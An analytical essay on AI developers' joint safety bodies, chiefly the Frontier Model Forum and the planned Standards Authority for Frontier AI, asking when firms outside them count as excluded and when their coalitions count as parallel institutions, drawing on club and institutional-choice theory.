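# Parallel institutions formed by AI developers outside the established safety bodies

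## The established AI safety bodies and who is outside them

The companies that build the most capable AI systems compete with each other, but they also cooperate on safety through joint organisations. The best known is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning another, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Most AI developers belong to neither. They may not want to join, may not meet the conditions, or may not have been invited, and in many cases the reason is not on record. Some have started organisations that do part of the same work, with their own members and rules. Whether these parallel bodies make AI safer or merely divide the effort depends first on what the existing bodies do and whom they leave out.

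### What a safety body does

The simplest task is passing on warnings. Suppose a company finds a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Publishing it would help attackers as well as defenders, but keeping it secret could leave other companies' models open to the same trick. A private channel lets developers fix the flaw before it spreads. In an issue brief on incident reporting, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) says the aim is to pool what companies know about specific risks, and recommends learning from cybersecurity, where threat intelligence sharing is more mature. A developer might also use the channel to brief a government agency, unprompted, on a new capability or on early results from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

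Agreeing on how to evaluate models is slower. Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could, for example, help someone produce a dangerous pathogen. If each company invents its own test and pass mark, nobody can compare the results, and companies with lenient tests release their models sooner than those with strict ones. A shared body can set common standards, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists several attempts to do so in biology. One brief describes a core threshold, the point at which a model's biological capabilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Another sorts test results into those that firms should publish, those they should share only with trusted experts, and those they should keep private.

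Safety bodies also pay for research that no single company has much reason to fund alone. The Forum's founders and several philanthropies set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund in late 2023. It awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that the research group SecureBio wrote to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. The Meridian Institute first ran the fund, and the Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

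Outsiders get much of this for free. The Forum publishes its briefs and technical reports, and safety teams, regulators and academics can obtain the virology test. Members also get access to the confidential channel and help draft practices that governments or customers may later use to judge whether a developer is careful.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The four founders announced the Forum in July 2023. In a joint statement, published as Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised safety research, a public library of evaluations and a secure way to share information among companies and governments. They also promised to help with applications in areas such as cancer detection and climate change, which is no longer one of the Forum's aims. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page now lists three mandates: best practices and support for standards, the science of safety, and information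 sharing. It emphasizes large-scale dangers, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks.

The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business associations, and says it does not lobby. Its members' fees fund it. Executive director Chris Meserole leads the staff, and an operating board of representatives from the member companies oversees the organization. Four of the six board members listed in the annual report hold posts in policy or public affairs. Operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which is small for an industry of this size.

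Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024. The Forum said at the time that each had to show that it was "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models and had a record of building safeguards into development. No other company is publicly known to have joined since. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026, names the same six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

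The Frontier Model Forum has stricter entry conditions than the phrase "industry association" might suggest. Its *Membership* page lists three criteria, which the December 2025 annual report repeats in shorter form.

- Capability. The firm must give evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or to deploy them at scale.
- A track record of safety. The firm must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It must also show that it reviews safety throughout a model's life, that such a review may delay or suspend a release, and that it supports outside research, including third-party evaluations.
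- A commitment to contribute. The firm must take part in workshops and activities and help to pay for the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

The safety criterion screens for public positions as well as competence, since a developer that considers talk of catastrophic risk overblown would have to say otherwise in public before it could join. A young company might meet the capability criterion but still fail because it lacks written procedures, which take staff and time to produce. The criteria also leave much to the Forum's judgement, since it has published no score or checklist with them, and its existing members oversee it.

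In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement, which made the benefits of membership more concrete. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that the Forum and the members' experts and lawyers spent a year defining its scope. The agreement enables firms to share information but does not oblige them to. It covers vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (the planting of harmful examples in a model's training data); threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as skill at offensive hacking or at acting without human direction.

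The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update is good evidence that firms use the channel, but it gives little indication of how much the channel achieves because it includes no count of items shared and no example of an attack that the sharing averted.

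The same update announced a plan to pilot information sharing with companies that are not members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". If the pilot goes ahead, outsiders could get some of the most valuable benefit of membership without the fee or the three-year commitment, which would weaken one reason for building a rival body. Meserole urged Congress to strengthen existing channels, arguing that trusted relationships work faster than "standing up new institutions from scratch". Within four months of this advice to policymakers, half of his organization's members were planning a new institution.

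### Frontier models and open-weight models

The definition of "frontier" determines who may join the Forum and, under some laws, who has duties. Loosely, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability then available. The Forum's 2023 definition was narrower, covering models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", which, read literally, would have disqualified any firm whose best model was only the second most capable.

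Under the Forum's current membership definition, a model counts if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either conventional benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The threshold therefore rises over time, about a year behind the leading models. For example, if the best model in wide use for at least a year scores 60 and the newest model scores 80, a developer whose model scores 65 still qualifies. The Forum says it deliberately made the definition broad to include more firms that could contribute.

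Lawmakers have preferred to use training compute, which is easier to measure than performance. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that EU law uses a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic that go into training a model, while California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. Compute and performance will not always identify the same companies, because an efficient developer could beat last year's best model while staying below both thresholds, and a wasteful one could cross both with a mediocre model.

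An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the trained numbers that determine how the model responds. Others can then run the model on their own machines and modify it, which makes it cheap to study and adapt. However, the developer cannot recall a dangerous version or keep users from removing the safeguards. Meserole's testimony gives one reason why this worries the Forum. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student can acquire the teacher's abilities without its protections. If someone then releases the student openly, anyone can use those abilities without safeguards.

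A company can publish weights and still belong to the established bodies. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all released open-weight models, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Developers whose main product is open fit less easily, because they may be unable to follow safety practices written for models that stay on a company's own servers.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

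SAFA originated in a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind. He called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

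FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation of the US brokerage industry, is a private body funded by its members. It writes rules of conduct, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. Its authority, however, rests on public law. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong, so a broker that dislikes FINRA's rules cannot leave and keep trading with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, supervises FINRA.

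Hassabis wanted government support too. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes his idea as a US-backed body, either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation. The White House drafted an executive order along these lines, but it stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to a lack of support within the Trump administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, points to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, which is compatible with Stan's explanation. 李 reports that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry before the government went any further.

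Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on a standards body, though they disagreed on whether safety talks between rivals need a waiver from antitrust law. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the body's provisional name and said that the companies would go ahead "without government oversight". FINRA's power depends mainly on legal backing, which SAFA would lack. SAFA could therefore bind only companies that agreed to be bound, unless customers, insurers or a later statute made its approval necessary. Stan notes that its enforcement powers remain undefined.

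The planned functions go beyond those of the Forum. In 李's account, SAFA would

- support third-party testing of models before deployment;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify how laboratories are to carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce and one of several government institutes that examine AI models, already does some of this testing. Some members of the group thought the center had too few resources for the job.

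The group had also not settled who could join. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers, a group that largely overlaps with publishers of open-weight models, were not expected to be included in the first round of assessments because the meaning of "frontier model" was still vague. They could come under SAFA's standards later if their models reached thresholds that SAFA itself would set. A developer outside the assessments avoids the burden of them but may later be measured against rules its competitors wrote. Some people in the industry already feared a new barrier to entry, above all for open-source developers. One person who had been involved with the Forum doubted the whole approach, arguing that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions to answer public worry.

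SAFA had not launched at the time of these reports. The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch it at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, and Stan still described it as a plan on 28 September. The working group was listing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, and had not yet approached all of them. At least one news aggregator has presented SAFA as already existing, which neither report supports. Nearly all the detail comes from The Information's unnamed sources, and Stan's outlet, The Next Web, had not verified it independently. OpenAI has confirmed that the project exists, but its final form could differ considerably from these reports.

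A looser arrangement overtook it in the meantime. On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, but it brings companies outside the Forum and companies outside the SAFA group into the same discussion.

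### The main outsiders

There is no documented case of the Frontier Model Forum refusing an applicant, so a company's absence from the list of six is no evidence that the Forum turned it away. The main developers outside it are these:

- xAI, Elon Musk's company. No reason is documented. It signed the White House accord, so it does not object to every common commitment on safety.
- Nvidia, which develops models as well as chips. No reason is documented. It also signed the accord, and in July 2026 it announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition for sharing safety and cyber-defence tools.
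- Mistral, the French developer. No reason is documented. Tech.eu lists it among the members of Nvidia's alliance.
- Cohere, of Canada. No reason is documented for its absence from the Forum.
- DeepSeek and the other Chinese developers. No reason is documented in any individual case.

SAFA has no members yet, so its outsiders are the companies missing from the group that is planning it:

- Meta. Here there is a stated position. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and holds that each company should answer for its own products, as ETV Bharat reports. Meta nevertheless belongs to the Forum, and four days after that report Zuckerberg signed an accord that provides for joint work on standards.
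- Microsoft and Amazon. Both belong to the Forum, and neither appears among SAFA's planners. No reason is documented.
- xAI. Musk publicly backed the call for a slower pace of development that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September. No reason is documented for xAI's absence from the group.
- Cohere. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts the need for guardrails and disputes who gets to write them, The Straits Times reports. That is an objection to the project, and no evidence has emerged that Cohere asked to take part.
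- Open-weight developers in general. The only reason on record is the unsettled definition of a frontier model, which accounts for their expected absence from the first assessments and leaves open whether they could become members.

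## What counts as exclusion and what counts as a parallel institution

Most developers outside the Frontier Model Forum have never explained their absence, and neither has the Forum. Calling one of them excluded requires evidence, as does calling an organisation it starts a rival. A firm is excluded if a refusal, an eligibility rule, a legal bar, a prohibitive cost or the lack of an invitation keeps it out. A firm can found a parallel body without having been excluded, and exclusion does not necessarily lead a firm to found one.

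### Forms of exclusion

Exclusion is clearest when a body formally refuses a developer's application. To establish that this happened, we would want a dated application, a dated decision and, ideally, confirmation from both sides. Such evidence might be hard to find for the Frontier Model Forum, even if it had refused applicants. The Forum gives an email address for membership enquiries, but its membership page sets out no procedure for deciding on applications and no right of appeal. If it informally told a developer "not yet", there might be no public record.

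A firm can also be ineligible under a stated criterion without ever applying. To establish this, an observer needs the text of the rule at the time and evidence that the firm did not meet it. The date matters because the Forum's capability threshold rises over time and firms release better models. Some criteria are factual, such as whether a firm has published safety guidelines. Others depend on judgement, such as whether its support for safety research is sufficient, and an observer cannot establish that a firm fails these without knowing how the body applies them.

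Legal bars come from outside the body. Sanctions might forbid the body to deal with a company, or export controls might stop its members from exchanging technical information with one. Showing that a legal bar kept a company out requires evidence of the law or order and evidence that the body or the company acted on it. A Chinese developer's absence from an American association does not show that a law kept it out, because it may never have considered joining.

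Cost excludes a firm that wants to join but cannot reasonably pay. The Forum's membership page gives no fee, but the Forum took in $3 million in its 2025 financial year. If six members paid equal shares of that, each paid about $500,000, or $1.5 million over the three-year minimum. That is little for a company that trains frontier models, so the fee alone probably keeps out few firms that would otherwise qualify. The staff needed to write and run safety procedures may cost a small developer more. A convincing case that cost excluded a firm would include a comparison of the whole expense with the firm's budget and evidence that the firm tried to join, for example by asking for a lower fee.

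Not being invited can amount to exclusion only if a laboratory needs an invitation to join. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning SAFA among themselves, and no report describes a way for another laboratory to take part. Calling Cohere excluded from the drafting would also require some sign that it would have accepted a place, and its chief executive's criticism of the project does not settle whether it would have.

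A company that chose not to join can look the same from outside as one that was excluded. Good evidence of a choice would be a declined invitation or a statement the company made at the time. Mark Zuckerberg's rejection of industry-wide coordination is such evidence for Meta and SAFA, though it is incomplete because nobody has reported that the planners offered Meta a place. Statements from before a split deserve more weight than later ones, because a company that has started a rival body gains by saying it was shut out, and the established body gains by saying the company was uninterested.

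A firm is excluded if it had no say in a decision. A member that loses a vote is not excluded, because it took part in the decision and can usually raise the matter again. For example, the browser makers that formed their own group after being outvoted at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, had taken part as members. Membership lists, together with minutes or vote counts, would show that a firm was outvoted rather than excluded.

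Where no such evidence exists, it is safest to call the firm an outsider and leave the reason blank.

### A laboratory that will not publish a framework

Ineligibility and choice are hardest to separate when a firm could satisfy a rule but prefers not to. In one hypothetical case, a laboratory's newest model easily outperforms last year's best. The laboratory publicly acknowledges that frontier models are risky, has delayed a release after an internal review, pays for outside testing and is willing to fund the Forum for three years. However, it has no safety framework (published guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models) and declines to write one. It then founds a rival body with several other developers.

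The case for calling the laboratory excluded starts with the Forum's requirement that members publicly disclose such guidelines. An application would presumably fail, so the laboratory need not submit one to show that it is excluded. The fact that the laboratory could comply does not settle the question. If a body admitted only firms that kept their model weights private, open-weight developers could comply by giving up their way of doing business, but most people would still say that the rule excluded them. Similarly, under the employment law doctrine of constructive dismissal, a court can treat a resignation as a dismissal because the employer made it intolerable to stay.

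The laboratory could add that its competitors oversee the Forum, and that the rule it fails to meet is about publication. It may evaluate its models as carefully as any member does but worry that a public document would help rivals or expose it to lawsuits if it broke a commitment. On this view, the Forum has rejected a careful developer for not publishing a document.

The case against calling this exclusion is that the rule requires little that the laboratory lacks. The laboratory already runs safety reviews that it could describe, and the Forum's criteria do not prescribe what the guidelines must contain. The requirement is also clearly connected to members' joint work. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*, the Forum refines the concept of such frameworks and establishes best practices for developing them. A member without one would have less to contribute,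 and other members could not easily compare its practices with theirs. If every unmet condition counted as exclusion, the word would cover anyone who disliked a club's rules, and almost no one would count as having chosen not to join.

I think the case against calling this exclusion is stronger, because the laboratory could easily comply and the rule serves the Forum's purpose. The laboratory is ineligible but has chosen to remain so, and describing its new organisation as a refuge for excluded developers would be misleading. Small changes to the facts would reverse my conclusion. If the Forum required members to be able to withdraw any model after release, an open-weight developer could not comply. If the laboratory published a framework and the Forum rejected it without giving reasons, the Forum would have to explain an actual refusal.

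### Four tests for a parallel body

The laboratory's new organisation must pass four tests to count as a parallel body, regardless of why its founders were outside the established safety bodies.

- **Overlapping function.** It does some of the established body's work, such as setting safety standards or passing on warnings. Partial overlap is enough, but a shared interest in AI risk is not.
- **Separate membership.** It has its own members and its own way of admitting them. Some may have dual membership, belonging to the established body as well.
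- **Its own rule-making.** Its members can adopt standards or procedures without the established body's approval. A charter, a voting rule or a published standard would be evidence of this.
- **Continuing organisation.** Somebody is responsible for the work after the launch. There may be a staff and a budget, or an existing institution may run the body on the members' behalf.

A lobbying coalition does not count as a parallel institution, even if it has members, a board and an office, because its function is to influence lawmakers. An association that lobbied and also wrote safety standards would count as parallel for its standards work.

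A product partnership exists to build something its members can use or sell. Its agreements set out what each member contributes, but not how members must test or release their other models. A joint pledge may include rules on testing and release, but nobody is in charge of those rules after the signing.

A caucus stays inside the established body. For example, the Forum members that release open-weight models might meet before each board meeting to agree on a position, with a chair and a regular schedule. They would still need the Forum's procedures to turn their position into a common practice, and they would have no separate membership. The caucus would become a parallel body only if it began to admit its own members and issue its own standards.

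### The Nemotron Coalition

In March 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced the Nemotron Coalition with eight other companies: Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Mistral, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab. None of the nine companies belongs to the Forum, so the coalition looks at first like a parallel body built by outsiders.

Its main work, however, is making a model. Mistral and Nvidia were to develop a base model together and train it on Nvidia's cloud service. The other members would supply data, evaluations and expertise for the later stages of training. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, offered evaluation datasets and information about how models perform in real use. The finished model would be open for others to adapt and would form the basis of Nemotron 4, Nvidia's own family of models. Members would continue to develop their own models and platforms.

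The coalition passes the test of separate membership, and it has lasted beyond its launch. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that two security companies, ReversingLabs and Veracode, joined CrowdStrike as the coalition's cybersecurity partners in December. They are to contribute data and expertise to make open models better at cybersecurity tasks. This could have safety benefits, but it is still work on a product. On rule-making, Nvidia mentions no board, voting procedure or conditions of entry in its launch announcement, and says only that members "may contribute" what they know. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia expands open AI model portfolio and enlists partners for frontier development* (2026) described the arrangement as a set of partnerships, which seems right.

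Sharing a model is not enough to make a group a parallel body, even if the model spreads safety practices without formal rules because developers who build on it start with whatever safeguards it has. A popular open-weight model from a single company does the same, and nobody would call that company a parallel body. Nvidia has also done more recognisable safety work elsewhere, developing Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for assessing and reducing security risks in models, with Microsoft and partners from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a separate coalition.

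Handing control of the Nemotron Coalition to an independent host could give it rules of its own, which would change part of the verdict. The coalition would still need to take on safety work for more than its own models. Nvidia made a similar transfer in November, when it donated OpenShell, its software for running AI agents, to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. ITPro's *The Jensen Huang controversy overshadowed a major open source announcement at Nvidia* reports that the organisations using OpenShell and the wider community will now govern it.

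### The White House Accord

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September comes closer in function. AI Central, an opinion newsletter critical of the large laboratories, describes a one-page, 308-word document with four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities during training and deployment, empower an internal team to verify its controls, submit to an independent external auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. A safety body might recommend similar practices.

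However, nobody is responsible for making them happen. The newsletter found no enforcement mechanism, named auditors, deadlines or consequences for a company that does nothing. The accord is a joint pledge by six companies, four of which are also Forum members. The signatories do not amount to a membership, because the accord has no known procedure for admitting a seventh. Their promise to meet regularly on standards could be the beginning of a body, but the meetings would need someone to run them and a way to adopt decisions.

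AI Central argues that the accord could nonetheless shut competitors out. The accord says its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations", and the newsletter says every signatory already has the four layers in place. Open-weight developers and smaller companies would have to build them from scratch. The worry about cost is reasonable, but it concerns exclusion from a market under a future law, and legislators might copy the accord or might exempt small firms. The accord does not currently keep anyone out of any organisation.

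### The Paris call

The Paris call for AI safety and security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026, is the hardest of these cases because its plans are more ambitious. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories committed to creating a common framework for evaluating and managing the risks of advanced models. The evaluations would cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and loss of control over AI systems. Signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. They also promised better early warnings and incident reports. Much of this overlaps with the Forum's work, although the Forum has no government members.

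Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the declaration, along with ten companies and four civil society groups. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* reports that the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary attended the meeting, but does not list their countries as signatories. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan as an endorser, probably because it confuses attendees with signatories.

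Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit reported on the call, and Amazon is also missing from NTV's list, so only half of the Forum's members signed. BetaKit gives no reason for the absences. The call remains open to new endorsements, which makes it hard to describe Google or Meta as excluded. Their absence also does not show that either company has decided never to sign.

The call falls short of creating an organisation. NTV reports a commitment to set up a structured framework for cooperation, but ABC Color says only that the signatories will study creating a more specific international cooperation mechanism. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or system of sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection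 to the call's contents, but that it would not work without regulators and people to follow it up.

Governments had made an even more tentative proposal in September. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that twenty countries, including Canada, Finland and Norway, said UN members should "explore creating an international institution" to set standards and enable verification. That proposal falls short of founding an institution. The Paris signatories have gone further by agreeing on particular tasks, but they have still only made a joint pledge.

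The public repository may change that. Somebody will have to decide which results qualify, check that they follow the standard format and keep the collection up to date. If the signatories create an office for this and give it authority over the common framework, the Paris call will have produced a parallel body. They may instead hand the work to an existing institution. ABC Color reports that they intend to build on the international network for advanced AI measurement, evaluation and science. If they do, the call could strengthen an established body without creating another.

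## Why outsiders sometimes build their own body

Running a safety body takes money, staff and years of negotiation, and an outsider that wants to start one has to persuade some of its competitors to join. The case for going to this trouble has four premises:

1. Membership of a safety body brings benefits that non-members do not get.
2. The outsider cannot get those benefits from the established body on terms it accepts.
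3. Enough other developers are in the same position.
4. A new body's benefits would exceed its costs.

The second premise is true of the hypothetical laboratory that declined to publish a safety framework, just as it is of a laboratory whose application failed. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a new body can have more benefits than drawbacks and still be a worse choice than a simpler option. The fourth premise should be that the new body is better than the outsider's best alternative, which might be to write the framework and join.

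Economists and political scientists have studied each of these steps, but mostly in clubs and governments. Their findings about governments apply only partly to AI developers. Governments, for example, are not subject to antitrust law and cannot be bought by a competitor.

### What members get that outsiders do not

The usual starting point for the first premise is James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). Economists had divided goods into purely private ones, which one person or family uses, and purely public ones, which everybody can use at once. A shared swimming pool falls between the two, and economists now call such goods club goods. Each family that joins reduces the others' bills, and a fence keeps out those who have not paid, but beyond some point another family makes the pool too crowded. The club is the right size when the saving from one more member equals the loss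 from crowding. If the pool costs C and each of n identical members gets a benefit B(n), the best size is the n that maximises B(n) − C/n.

The Frontier Model Forum's published briefs are public goods, while its confidential channel is more like a private swimming pool, which members share and outsiders can't use. When one member learns of a jailbreak through the channel, the others can still use the same warning. The channel's equivalent of crowding is the risk of leaks. A seventh member would bring discoveries that help everybody, but a dangerous prompt could then leak from one more company. The members might sensibly stop admitting companies well before they ran out of competent candidates, without wishing any harm to those left outside.

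The first premise therefore holds mainly for the channel and the drafting of common practices. The channel is probably more useful to companies that run their models on their own machines than to open-weight developers. Those companies can act on a warning by changing the safeguards for every user, while an open-weight developer cannot fix the copies in other people's hands.

Buchanan relied on everyday observation, noting that middle- and low-income communities organised shared swimming pools while people in high-income communities had their own. If safety work follows the same pattern, the richest outsiders may have the least interest in any club.

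### Cheaper things to try first

An outsider can wait, try to qualify, lobby for different entry rules, sue or act alone. Waiting has no drawbacks at first, and a company that hopes to join the Forum's information-sharing pilot has a reason to be patient. But meanwhile it receives no warnings, and the members may settle practices it wanted to influence. Qualifying is the obvious course for a company that lacks only a document, but it doesn't help one whose models are too weak.

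Lobbying is slower for outsiders than for members because outsiders have no vote and must persuade the members or get a government to pressure them. A lawsuit might in principle force a body to admit a company, but sharing at the Forum is voluntary, so a company that entered by court order might hear very little. A rich developer could pay for its own red-teaming and swap warnings with one or two companies it trusts, but it would miss any attack that only its other competitors had seen.

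Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013), expect governments to try four options, roughly in order of difficulty. Governments first *use* the institution that already handles the problem, such as the World Health Organization (WHO) for a new virus. If several institutions could handle it, they *select* one, which is called forum shopping. For example, they could take a North American trade dispute to the regional trade agreement or to the World Trade Organization (WTO). If no institution fits, they *change* the basic rules of an existing one, for example by revising its treaty. They *create* a new institution only in the rare cases where the other options won't work, most often after a breakdown or a major crisis such as the Second World War.

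This order follows from how Jupille and colleagues think people decide. They think governments take the first option that is good enough, whereas standard theory assumes that governments work out the distant consequences of every option and choose the best. They also think risk and uncertainty make governments even more cautious. An existing institution can therefore last for decades even when better designs are available.

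They test this on cases from international commerce since the nineteenth century. One is the Mixed Courts of Egypt, the first international tribunals for commercial disputes. Merchants began calling for such a system around the middle of that century, but the courts opened only in 1876, after long negotiations between the trading nations. By the mid-1920s they were deciding nearly 24,000 cases a year. Many people evidently needed the courts, but that need was not enough to create them quickly.

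An AI developer following this sequence would use the Forum's published work, then perhaps take its models to a government institute for testing, then press for new entry rules, and only then consider founding its own body. Without a vote, an outsider is less likely than a member to change the rules, so it may reach the last step sooner than the theory predicts.

Founding a new body can also be easier than negotiating a treaty. In *Choosing low-cost institutions in global governance*, Abbott and Faude dispute the view that creating an institution is a last resort. They point to informal bodies that need no treaty, carry less risk and are easier to alter. These advantages make governments more willing to start something new. However, E-IR's *Low-Cost Institutions* explains that such bodies cannot adopt legally binding rules or run strong monitoring and enforcement, which makes them unsuitable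 where members have strong incentives to break their promises. An informal body of AI developers could therefore maintain a shared list of jailbreaks, which could work without much enforcement, but it probably could not hold members to a promise to delay a profitable release.

### When a threat to leave works

Threatening to build a rival institution may be enough to win concessions from the existing one. In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), the political scientist Phillip Lipscy argues that the strength of this threat depends on what the existing institution does. Many kinds of donor can give development aid effectively, so a country dissatisfied with one aid institution can take its money elsewhere. An institution that manages financial crises has to watch the whole world economy and raise large sums at short notice, which favours having only one. Lipscy therefore expects aid institutions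 to give way to dissatisfied members or lose them, while a crisis lender can refuse their demands and remain important.

Lipscy's best evidence is Japan's campaign for more influence in the World Bank, which lends for development, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which handles crises. From the early 1980s Japan asked both institutions for more votes, more Japanese staff and more recognition of its ideas about development, and threatened to withhold money if it did not get them. It succeeded much sooner at the World Bank. The comparison is persuasive because the same country made similar demands of both over the same period, which rules out many other explanations. Lipscy's book adds cases that include satellite communications, the management of internet domain names and the League of Nations. *Explaining Institutional Change* (Lipscy, 2015) also uses the World Bank and the IMF to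 test the theory.

On this theory, AI safety covers several policy areas. Anyone with money can pay for safety research, so the AI Safety Fund would be easy to replace. Warnings about attacks are more like crisis lending, since a channel for sharing them is more useful when it includes every company likely to discover an attack. An outsider could plausibly threaten to start a rival research fund, but it would have more trouble convincing the Forum's members that it could replace their warning channel.

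Lipscy's cases concern dissatisfied members, who can withdraw money and support by leaving. An outsider has never contributed either, so opening a rival body would not immediately reduce the fees the Forum collects. A rival would have to threaten the Forum in some other way, perhaps by attracting its existing members or by giving governments a second source of industry advice.

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives a reason to doubt that competition always improves an institution. It distinguishes *exit*, in which dissatisfied customers or members leave, from *voice*, in which they complain and press for improvement. The option to leave can give complaints more force, but when people do leave, the institution can lose those who complain most. Nigeria's railways, for example, remained poor despite competition from lorries. Hirschman argued that the railways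 could do without the lost revenue, and that the customers who might have forced them to improve had gone. A parallel body could similarly reduce the pressure on the Forum to improve by diverting its most energetic critics.

*Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) examines what happens when neither complaint nor threat succeeds. Multilateralism, meaning cooperation among three or more states, becomes contested when a dissatisfied coalition, which may include non-members, uses one institution to challenge another. The definition requires that the challenged institution have a mission and settled rules, that the coalition move its activity to a second institution, and that the second institution's rules or practices conflict with the first's or significantly modify them. The last requirement is stricter than the test for a parallel body, which only has to do overlapping work.

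The challenge takes one of two forms. In *regime shifting*, the coalition moves to an existing institution. During the 1980s, rich countries wanted stronger patent protection but could not get it from the World Intellectual Property Organization, where each country had one vote and developing countries wanted weaker rules. The rich countries moved the issue into trade negotiations, and developing countries accepted the resulting agreement because they feared exclusion from the new trading system. In *competitive regime creation*, the coalition founds its own institution. An AI developer that took its safety work to an existing standards organisation would be doing something like regime shifting, while starting a parallel body would be closer to regime creation.

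According to Morse and Keohane, a coalition that fails to change an institution from within is likely to challenge it only if the coalition has somewhere else to go and the institution fails to adapt. If the coalition has no alternative, the institution carries on as before. If the coalition does have one, the institution will usually adapt to avoid losing authority. Adaptation fails if the institution does not believe the threat, or if someone with the power to block reform does so.

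The Children's Vaccine Initiative illustrates both failures. In 1990 the WHO and four other organisations agreed to form it to carry vaccines from research to delivery. The WHO had resisted the idea, then brought the initiative inside its own structure, gave priority to its existing vaccine programmes and limited the initiative's work with private companies. When critics tried to move the initiative to the World Bank in the late 1990s, the WHO shut it down, perhaps because it underestimated how dissatisfied they were. In 2000 the critics founded the vaccine alliance GAVI outside the WHO, with significant support from the Gates Foundation. By agreeing to the initiative, the WHO had postponed a rival for about ten years without satisfying the people who wanted one. The Forum's planned pilot for non-members could likewise delay a rival without satisfying them if it gives them little of value.

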